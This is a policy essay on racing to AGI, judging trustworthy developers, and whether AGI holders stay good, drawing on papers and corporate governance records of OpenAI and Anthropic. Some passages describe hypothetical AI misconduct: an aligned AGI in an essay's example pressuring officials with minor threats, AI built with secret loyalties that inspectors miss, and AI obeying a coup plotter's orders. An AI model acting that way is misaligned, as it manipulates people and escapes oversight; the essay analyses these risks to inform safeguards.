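*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, including misuse of an aligned AGI, preventive war and a gradual handover of power to AI. Solving alignment would directly remove only one of the five. They also doubt that winning would give a country control over the losers. Instead, countries could make enforceable safety agreements or threaten to sabotage any project that gets close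 to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that such threats could escalate to war and would probably work only for a time.

They express the dangers, and their doubts about the prize, by changing two numbers in a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| What happens | A country's payoff, as racers see it | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
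| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Racers believe a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Under the revised payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but racing is still better than losing if the rival races. The case for holding back therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

*Against racing to AGI* uses the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, but they can also be taken literally to calculate how far restraint would have to lower the chance that the rival races. Suppose that chance is 90% if the country races. With the revised payoffs, the country should hold back if doing so would lower the chance to below 60%. With the racers' payoffs, restraint would have to lower it to below 27%.

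Rendall and colleagues identify three risks for the United States: it might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over research that looked harmless, but one might if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. A race would also make the existing conflict over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China stays calm just as the American lead becomes most valuable, and then either accepts American terms or loses a confrontation without inflicting more damage than the United States can bear.

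### How large is the lead, and would it last?

American models are only slightly ahead of Chinese ones, but the United States has far more computing power. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argued in late October that the more important American advantage was having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic also cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

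Parrack thinks this makes pacing feasible. As AI takes over more of the work, computing power increasingly replaces staff, so the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies equally split a nine-to-one advantage in chips, each would have less than twice as many as a single Chinese project.

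Whether a lead of any size brings lasting dominance is much less certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI might easily overpower rivals 15 steps behind it, but not a rival one step behind. Rivals can also stay close by copying a model through distillation, attacking the data centres that run it, or stealing its weights, the numbers produced by training that someone with enough chips needs to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states.

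A runaway intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one before a rival had time to copy anything. But it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would be dominant.

Bauschard asks what kind of lead matters. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and a country needs factories to turn a better drone design into an air force. This is a strong objection to treating a few months' lead in models as military superiority, but it would be weaker against a system that could also quickly design and run the factories.

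Anthropic's paper describes an open-ended contest in which a lead short of total dominance still gives democracies time and bargaining power. Herd's moratorium would require a much larger lead, because the first owners must be able to find and stop every other project. If leads are short-lived, a Chinese lead would also be less frightening, so there would be less reason to race.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

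A lead over China doesn't give an American company time to slow down if its closest competitor is also American. If it stops for three months to test a model, it may lose its customers to that competitor even if it stays ahead of every Chinese lab. This is why Amodei's second step asks companies in democracies to slow down together, which he says is legally difficult without help from governments.

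In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. This is evidence that a leading company will give up part of its lead for safety, although six weeks is much less than a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and that even the best safety practices in the industry are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead helps Anthropic raise standards but also "accelerates the field".

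A government would also have to want safety. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that it would, since the Trump administration has said it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States. However, Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

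Building up the lead also leaves less time for research. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. If AGI is four years away at a normal pace and two years away in a race, a leader that raced and then stopped for a year just before AGI would give researchers three years, one fewer than if nobody had raced. That last year might be worth more than the others, since researchers would be studying the most capable models. But the plan works only if the leader does stop, when it has more to lose by stopping than ever before.

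### Was China racing anyway?

Chinese leaders want their country to be strong in AI. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, and to large-scale smuggling. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. But a government can want to be strong in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. Anthropic itself describes Beijing's AI+ programme as giving high priority to using AI across the economy and the state.

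Rendall and colleagues base their view that China is not yet racing partly on China's public statements and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. They also note that neither side has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. *Against racing to AGI* made a similar case in July 2025, noting that governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, that researchers still moved between the two countries, and that many leading models were free to download.

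Some of that evidence has weakened. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Public statements are also a poor guide to a secret programme, and a country short of chips might hold back only because it has to. Still, the evidence does not support the assumption that makes holding back look worst, which is that China will race whatever the United States does.

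China's next moves may depend partly on how it sees the American lead. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead could provoke China to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects, the kind of early strike that Bostrom feared. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place, as a lasting American lead of 12 to 24 months would.

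## How could anyone tell a good actor from a bad one?

The United States and China would each want evidence that the other could be trusted before letting it build AGI first. What counts as evidence depends on what "good actor" means, and people use the term in two different ways.

When OpenAI launched in 2015 and promised to share its AI with everyone, the journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, so a large number of AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. In *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander thought they should worry instead about Dr. Amoral, who is racing Dr. Good to build AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will keep testing until confident that the AI is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and just wants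 to finish first.

Dr. Amoral would win any fair race by skipping tests that take years. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good's team, and he opposed publishing AI designs because Dr. Amoral could download them and use them without testing. He worried little about Dr. Evil. He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would be in control of it.

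Alexander therefore uses "good" to mean careful, while in ordinary speech a good person is someone who means well. A patient dictator who tested an AI for ten years before using it to rule the world would be as careful as Dr. Good, while a kind professor who skipped the tests would count as Dr. Amoral.

If AI is very hard to control, carelessness is the bigger danger. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) worried less about terrorists than about well-intentioned university researchers with millions in venture capital, because he thought the result would be the same and the researchers were far more likely to get there first. But if researchers solve intent alignment, as Herd expects, the owner's intentions matter a great deal. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, warn that a sadist with such technology could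 cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to stop it. Anyone who thinks that would be worse than extinction has no reason to welcome a malevolent owner's success in controlling AI.

### Four tests

A candidate might be a person, a company, a government or a coalition. People who argue about whether to trust one tend to point to its motives, its competence and caution, its accountability to others, or its conduct.

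Observers can judge a candidate's motives by reading its charter, talking to former colleagues and looking at what it has given up for its principles, but all of this evidence can mislead them. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychologists mostly measure malevolent traits through interviews and questionnaires, where a clever person can lie. Former colleagues are harder to fool, but a candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day be harder to cheat, but researchers would have to develop them by studying known psychopaths, who probably differ from those who never get caught.

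Experienced politicians have also misjudged dictators. Churchill said that "poor Chamberlain" had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of these statements may have been diplomacy, but many intellectuals who had no alliance to protect also praised dictators.

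Motives are also hard to judge when the candidate is an institution. A president's good intentions in 2027 are weak evidence about whoever will control the country's AGI in 2030. A test based on stated motives would admit almost anyone with an admirable mission statement, including OpenAI in 2015.

Competence and caution are easier to observe than good intentions. A developer can publish its safety tests, let outsiders run their own, and delay a product that fails. It can also cheat by choosing easy tests or defining danger narrowly. Waiting is evidence of caution only when the developer has something to lose by it, so a company with no close rival reveals little by taking its time. Judging developers on competence and caution alone would also admit a patient dictator who had both, while excluding well-meaning people who lacked either.

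An actor is accountable if somebody else can stop it. Observers can check this without knowing anyone's intentions, by finding out who can dismiss its leader, who can halt a launch and whether auditors may publish what they find. But formal powers may not work in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment if the executives wanted to go ahead.

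Democracies and international bodies would be more accountable than one-party states or founder-controlled companies. That may not reassure foreigners, since a Brazilian who is worried about American AGI can't vote for the American president. Accountability also doesn't guarantee caution, because voters may want their government to win the race to AGI.

Conduct is the hardest of the four to fake, because a candidate has to behave well for years and pass up opportunities. However, a bad actor may do that while it is weak and being watched. A conduct test also favours established actors over newcomers, who have no record, and it can favour secretive actors over open ones, whose mistakes are public. Forethought's "good standing" is a narrow test of this kind, since it depends mainly on whether a country has stopped training frontier models.

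### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether outsiders test models before release and how the company treats whistleblowers. A panel of seven experts then graded them in six areas. These are the overall scores, where an A+ is worth 4.3, and the grades in the two areas that bear most directly on who should build AGI:

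| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers thought even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for this, but ranked them above the rest because they had done more relevant research and supported outside researchers.

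A comparison like this can show where a company's actions differ from its written policies. Reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that nothing at xAI connects a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

It is much harder to tell a bad company from a secretive one. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they hold four of the bottom five places. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it could not assess how well they protect their model weights. Reviewers disagreed about how to judge a company with no reported retaliation against whistleblowers, since it may treat them well or nobody may have heard from them.

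The overall scores also depend on what the institute chose to count. Sharing information counts as much as existential safety, so Anthropic's B+ for the first helps make up for its D+ for the second. The institute also counts whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would not count that in a company's favour.

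Even the company that makes a model may not know how it is used. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Yet when asked in an interview about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

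The index is more useful for ruling companies out than for deciding which to trust. If a company has no published safety framework and no way for employees to raise concerns, that is a fairly strong reason not to trust it with AGI, but a company that has both may still be a bad choice.

### Why bad actors get through

Nearly every actor thinks it is one of the good ones. Althaus and Baumann observe that people too readily see political opponents as ill-intentioned and tend to overlook their own side's misdeeds. Such disagreements are hard to settle. On the forum LessWrong, *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* opposed letting China buy an advanced Nvidia chip, partly because this would make China more likely to build AGI first and to do it recklessly. A European reader did not see how China could be more reckless than the United States. Another reader replied that things can always get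 worse, and that China's government would be better able to commit to a single course, which might mean strict limits on AI training or a national effort to reach superintelligence.

Both sides can cite the index. American companies took the top four places, but the three that failed were American, Chinese and European. A country's best company may also be a poor guide to how its government would behave if it took over the project.

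The second difficulty is that promises are easy to make before anyone has won. An actor that intends to break its word can promise as much as an honest one, so a promise is good evidence only if it would be harder for a dishonest actor to make than for an honest one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once pledged to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had since weakened or abandoned those pledges, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that they did this while their models were becoming more powerful.

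The new conditions are understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead. But a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is careless will probably lapse during a race, when people most need it.

A sacrifice is better evidence than a promise. Anthropic's lost contract is one example, and so is the six-week training delay it announced in November, after the index's evidence ended. But these sacrifices are small compared with the value of controlling AGI, so a bad actor who expected to dominate the world in three years could make them too.

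Finally, the people who most want power may be the worst people to have it. Althaus and Baumann focus on people who score very high on at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism (enjoying other people's pain). Machiavellian and narcissistic people are often obsessed with power or fame, and these traits may help them get it, so such people may be more common among leaders than in the general population.

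This is called adverse selection, which means that the process for choosing leaders attracts or favours the wrong people. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders chosen by lot would be, on average, as malevolent as everyone else, so a fierce contest that rewards ruthlessness could produce worse leaders than chance would. A race to AGI might be such a contest, since Dr. Amoral's willingness to skip the tests gives him an advantage.

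The most dangerous candidates might look careful. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common measures of psychopathy, has one group of items for traits such as cruelty, grandiosity and manipulativeness, and another for traits such as impulsiveness and reactive anger. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because self-control helps them avoid detection. Self-control would also help them pass a test of caution.

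The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann say only that malevolent people "might" be overrepresented among leaders, and that there is only fairly weak evidence that such people increase broad risks such as war. Historians may also be quicker to notice malevolence in leaders who caused disasters. But the argument holds even if most leaders are not psychopaths, because if only one or two builders create AGI, even a modest increase in the share of bad candidates matters.

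### How much would a good test help?

Suppose there are 20 candidates and 4 of them are bad. A test passes 90% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones. On average, 14.4 good candidates and 0.8 bad ones pass, so about 5% of those who pass are bad. If the world chooses one of them to build AGI, the test has cut the risk of choosing a bad one from 20% to about 5%.

Now suppose five approved candidates each get their own AGI. If each independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is about 24%. The table also shows what happens if bad candidates learn to fake the test, so that 60% of them pass, and if power attracts so many bad candidates that they make up half of the 20.

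| Situation | Chance that one holder is bad | Chance that at least one of five is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 67% |
| The test works as described | 5% | 24% |
| Bad candidates learn to fake it | 14% | 54% |
| Half the candidates are bad | 18% | 63% |
| Half are bad and they fake it | 40% | 92% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly faking and adverse selection can erase the benefit of a test. When both occur, a single approved holder is twice as likely to be bad as an actor picked at random from the original 20.

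Whether five holders are more dangerous than one depends on what a single bad holder could do. If an attacker usually wins, as Herd fears, one bad holder could cause a disaster. When the test works, the chance of having at least one is 24% with five holders and 5% with one. If the good majority can always contain the bad minority, as Altman hoped in 2015, a disaster would require at least three bad holders out of five. The chance of that is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single bad holder whom nobody could contain.

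That second figure depends heavily on the holders being independent. If they all passed the same test, they may all have exploited the same weakness in it, which would make a bad majority much more likely.

A stricter test would let fewer bad candidates through but would reject more good ones. Whoever runs the test could also abuse it. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government with an accepted test for malevolence might falsely label its opponents psychopaths. Similarly, a country or company that ran a test for AGI builders would have a reason to fail its rivals.

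### Rules you would accept from an enemy

Yudkowsky argues that builders should adopt a procedure they would want other builders to follow, including those whose values they abhor. This makes it less important to find a builder with the right values.

Yudkowsky proposed a procedure called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act on the wishes people turned out to share. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not give him what he wants. The AI would have to apply the same reasoning to much harder questions, including moral ones.

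To explain why rival builders might agree on this, Yudkowsky imagined a team of al-Qaeda programmers skilled and cautious enough to build a working superintelligence. The programmers are afraid of making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse, so they need advice that he might accept and that could still correct his deepest errors.

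The al-Qaeda programmers would tell Yudkowsky not to trust his present opinions, and to have the AI work out what he would think if he knew more. They would also tell him to include everyone in the world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims. He would want them to follow the same advice, so he concludes that he should follow it himself.

Nobody can settle who should be trusted by nominating themselves. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky removes the adviser's name from any advice before considering it, so Dennis can't advise him to give the world to Dennis. Yudkowsky also gives the programmers no special privilege, calling them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else.

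Governments could apply the same test to much simpler rules. American officials who would not accept "trust us, our system is better" from a Chinese AGI project can't expect China to accept it from them. If they would insist that a Chinese project admit foreign inspectors and let other countries shut it down, they should be ready to offer the same terms for an American project.

But the procedure doesn't remove the need to judge builders. Yudkowsky assumes that someone has already filtered out the Dennises and the people who never suspect that they might be wrong. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight over. Observers would no longer have to decide whether a builder's values were correct, but they would have to check that it was following the procedure.

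The procedure also could not begin right away. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, calls it far too difficult for a first AI. It says the first AI should do a limited task, and its builders could agree in advance to use the procedure for the second. Until then, the builders would hold enormous power, and everyone else would be relying on their promise to give it up.

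People might not agree on what a fair procedure is. One reader of the Arbital page objected that equal weight for every living person is only one option. Other procedures might include animals or past or future generations, or weight people by the influence they have now. Equal weight would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which could give them a reason to sabotage the plan.

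Arbital also considers what to do if 90% of humanity were still selfish after this reflection and wanted to create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests giving an idealised version of the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they voted no, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. After a second no, it would shut down. This might prevent a horrible outcome, but it does badly on Yudkowsky's own test, since few Americans would want even idealised al-Qaeda programmers to have a veto over the future.

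### Is putting your own side first disqualifying?

A commenter on the chip post proposed a much simpler test. By this test, people who want nobody to have AI are probably good, and people who want everyone to have it equally may be good too. But anyone who wants their own "band of good guys" to have it first, because they are good, is on the side of evil. The commenter made no exception for OpenAI or the United States.

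Under this rule, Amodei's coalition of democracies, Herd's first owners and Forethought's joint project would all fail. The rule is easy to apply because people who want their side to go first usually say so. It also gives no credit for claiming to be good, since dictators claim that too. But a bad actor could pass by claiming to want equality, and someone who sincerely wants it could still be dangerously careless.

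Refusing to distinguish good actors from bad ones can also harm people. Alexander imagined worried elites in the 1920s who wanted to stop any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. They discovered a bomb that anyone could make from the parts of a Model T engine, but that would blow up half the world if the maker got it slightly wrong. They sent the instructions to every household, and within a week mistakes had destroyed both hemispheres. Treating everyone equally had made everyone's safety depend on the most careless person. In the invented example above, giving AGI to five of the 20 candidates without testing them raises the chance of including a bad one from 24% to 67%.

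Alexander's parable has less force against people who want nobody to build AGI, since an effective ban would stop careless and careful builders alike. But someone would have to enforce the ban, and other countries would need to trust the enforcer not to build AGI in secret. Governments could choose the enforcer by a rule that requires no judgement of character. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used such a rule when it recognised as nuclear-weapon states those that had tested a bomb before 1967. A rule like this would be easier to apply than any of the four tests, but it would only pick out the states that had developed the technology first.

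The commenter's objection is strongest against a group that offers only its own judgment that it can be trusted. A group that wants to build AGI first could answer part of the objection by letting rivals inspect its work and giving them the power to stop it. Rivals would need to keep that power after the group had AGI, in case the group's character changed.

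## Would a good actor stay good once it held AGI?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, used to believe that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. In April 2025, he said he had changed his mind. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicted that AGI would arrive in such chaos that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power".

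Like Scott Alexander, he had opposed openness because he expected it to cause a race that somebody reckless or power-hungry would win. By 2025 he thought companies were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and he had become more worried about secrecy. He guessed the public typically heard about a new frontier capability three to nine months after it existed, and he expected companies to hide AGI for longer. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

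Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a misaligned AI that it believed was aligned. If the AI really was aligned, the group could use it to take over the US government and later the world. He hopes its members would give their power back, but nobody could force them to. He says he isn't confident about any of this.

### How good people might go wrong

Kindness could tempt a good actor to keep extending its power if stopping at any stage would mean letting people suffer. The essay *Alignment is not enough* gives the example of an imaginary company, Onus, that owns an aligned AGI. Its leader asks the AGI for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases. The AGI finds them, but health authorities are slow to use them, so it comes up with a plan to win officials over, partly through minor threats. Poverty also makes people ill, so the leader lobbies for redistribution and helps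 a favoured candidate into office. When an international crisis breaks out, the leader settles it and sets up new global institutions.

Kokotajlo's examples are pettier. The company's lawyers want AGI to help them defeat lawsuits, its security team wants help finding leakers, and its publicists want help beating critics. Its leaders may also fear that if they give up power, they will be put on trial for risks they took earlier, and they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

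Emergencies give even sincere people a reason to hold on to power. A builder who intends to hand over control may find that a rival has almost caught up, or that the next election could bring in somebody dangerous. Herd's plan has this problem because the first owners would themselves decide when it was safe to hand over control. Their reasons for waiting might be good, so outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from an excuse.

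Somebody else could also take over the project. Kokotajlo argues that even leaders who were plotting against humanity would tell the president about their AGI early. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut the project down. But if the leaders had already asked the president to help keep the technology from China, the whistleblower would look like a traitor. Honest leaders would want the government's protection too, so their AGI could end up serving whoever won the next election. If each new person in charge has a 5% chance of being bad, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten will be.

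The most worrying change is that a leader with AGI may no longer need other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI did their jobs, it might obey any order from the head of the institution. Somebody could also give it a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find, or keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. The plotters would also be taking a big risk, because they would have to hand power to an AI while removing the people who could keep it under control.

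A project could come to rule without planning to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government.

An AGI might talk its owner out of all this, but *Alignment is not enough* argues that even if the leader of Onus had an expert moral adviser, one person would still be deciding for everyone else. The essay also says companies are unlikely to build such an adviser, since they tend to train chatbots not to take sides on difficult moral questions.

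### OpenAI's promises

Nobody has yet seen a person or company hold the kind of AGI these arguments describe. But two leading developers promised at the start to benefit humanity, and we can see how well they kept those promises as they became rich and powerful.

OpenAI began with donors instead of investors. Its 2015 announcement called its research "free from financial obligations", and its 2018 Charter said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Donations didn't cover the cost of staying at the frontier, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, much as it would under a windfall clause.

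In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. If AGI could do the company's work, the staff would no longer have the power to rescue a chief executive or to restrain one.

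A year later, OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it completed a different restructuring that October. Here is how its terms changed:

| | 2015 announcement | 2018 Charter | October 2025 restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A non-profit | A non-profit | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors of a for-profit company |
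| What investors can earn | Nothing, as there are only donors | Nothing until 2019, then a capped return | An uncapped return |
| What happens if a safer rival is close to AGI | No specific promise, but free collaboration | OpenAI stops competing and assists it | No new promise |

The foundation received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. One of its committees can stop the release of a model on safety grounds. But at first, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Altman's newer principles also leave out the promise to assist a safer rival.

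This history is evidence about how the need for money affects an organization, not about what absolute power does to people. OpenAI loosened its terms because it needed investors, and an actor that already had AGI might not need any. But the attorneys general could protect the non-profit's control only because OpenAI still needed to satisfy them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, accepted investment from the start but tried to limit investors' influence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's main innovation was a trust whose special shares let its trustees elect a growing number of the company's directors. The trustees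 are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors.

This arrangement can fail when a board seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by a LessWrong user called loops, describes the board in early October 2026. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. Because the chief executive could break ties, those three could have outvoted the trust's directors.

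Later that month, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, disclosed that the seven founders would jointly hold a single special share. That share would carry 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however little of the company they owned. The trust would still elect most of the board, and the founders' share would normally decide the remaining seats. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power.

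The founders' voting power has some limits. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their share of the votes follows the public vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They lose that share once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Public shareholders generally can't change the outcome of any vote, although they bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion worth, in a sale that Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November was complete.

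This protects the company from investors who want it to move faster, and OpenAI's history suggests that this protection is worth having. It does much less to protect the world from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October, its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

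The trust may also be too slow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors, who can replace executives. This process might stop a gradual decline in standards, but an executive with a rapidly improving AGI might need only a few weeks to misuse it.

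The filing also shows that Anthropic is under commercial pressure. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is compatible with the speed limit Amodei proposed a month later if the limit applies to everyone, but it suggests that Anthropic's restraint depends heavily on what its competitors do.

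### When a government rejects the builder's limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance tested a different kind of promise. The company lost a contract, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1.

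*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic kept its limits, but the government could punish the company and turn to other suppliers. If there were only one AGI project, the government would have no other supplier and a much stronger reason to seize the project. The court's reasoning is also a problem for anyone who hopes that a conscientious builder will restrain a government. To do that, the builder must be able to stop its AI from carrying out the government's orders, and the court treated that ability as a danger.

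Some people will side with the Pentagon, since Americans elected their government and nobody elected Anthropic. Others will point out that checks exist to stop a government that plans mass surveillance. Both objections are reasonable, and they are good reasons not to leave either a company or a president in sole control.

### Checks that do not depend on character

Kokotajlo's main remedy is for companies to be open about what their AI can do while keeping model weights away from terrorists. Once its AI reached a certain level, a company would have to publish its best internal test results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to models it was still using only internally. It would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why its AI doesn't endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission.

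He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking safety. It would also help some bad actors, but he expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate this drawback, and he thinks China will probably find out through spying anyway. The Manhattan Project, for example, kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress more successfully than from Stalin.

Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions. If a published test showed that an AI could plan a coup, the public would know about the danger but might be unable to remove it. Openness therefore works best when a court, a legislature or a competitor can still act on the information.

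Outside auditors could look for problems that published test results would miss. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends checking AI for secret loyalties and training it to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic has promised to invite auditors in, but a company that does this voluntarily can also end their access. Auditors would be a stronger check if the law guaranteed their access and let them report to somebody with the power to stop the project.

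*Alignment is not enough* suggests splitting control of the AGI among a council of major states, including the United States and China, with each member holding part of a secret key to its servers. The AGI would do only what every member approved. They would easily agree on cancer research, but probably not on military projects.

Requiring unanimity would make abuse difficult, but it would also block many useful projects. If six members each had an independent 90% chance of approving a proposal, it would pass only 53% of the time. The key would not stop a member that had secretly copied the AGI, so the council would need excellent security as well as good voting rules.

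### One project or several?

Another way to avoid relying on one builder's character is to have more than one builder. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects. They find the answer very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

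With several projects, rival experts could notice misconduct and would have a reason to expose it. Competing companies also have to sell their best AI to keep up, which gives everyone else access to it. A single project could keep its best AI to itself, and it would probably be closer to the government. Its designers could require it to sell access and accept oversight, but it could ignore those rules more easily than it could ignore competitors. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

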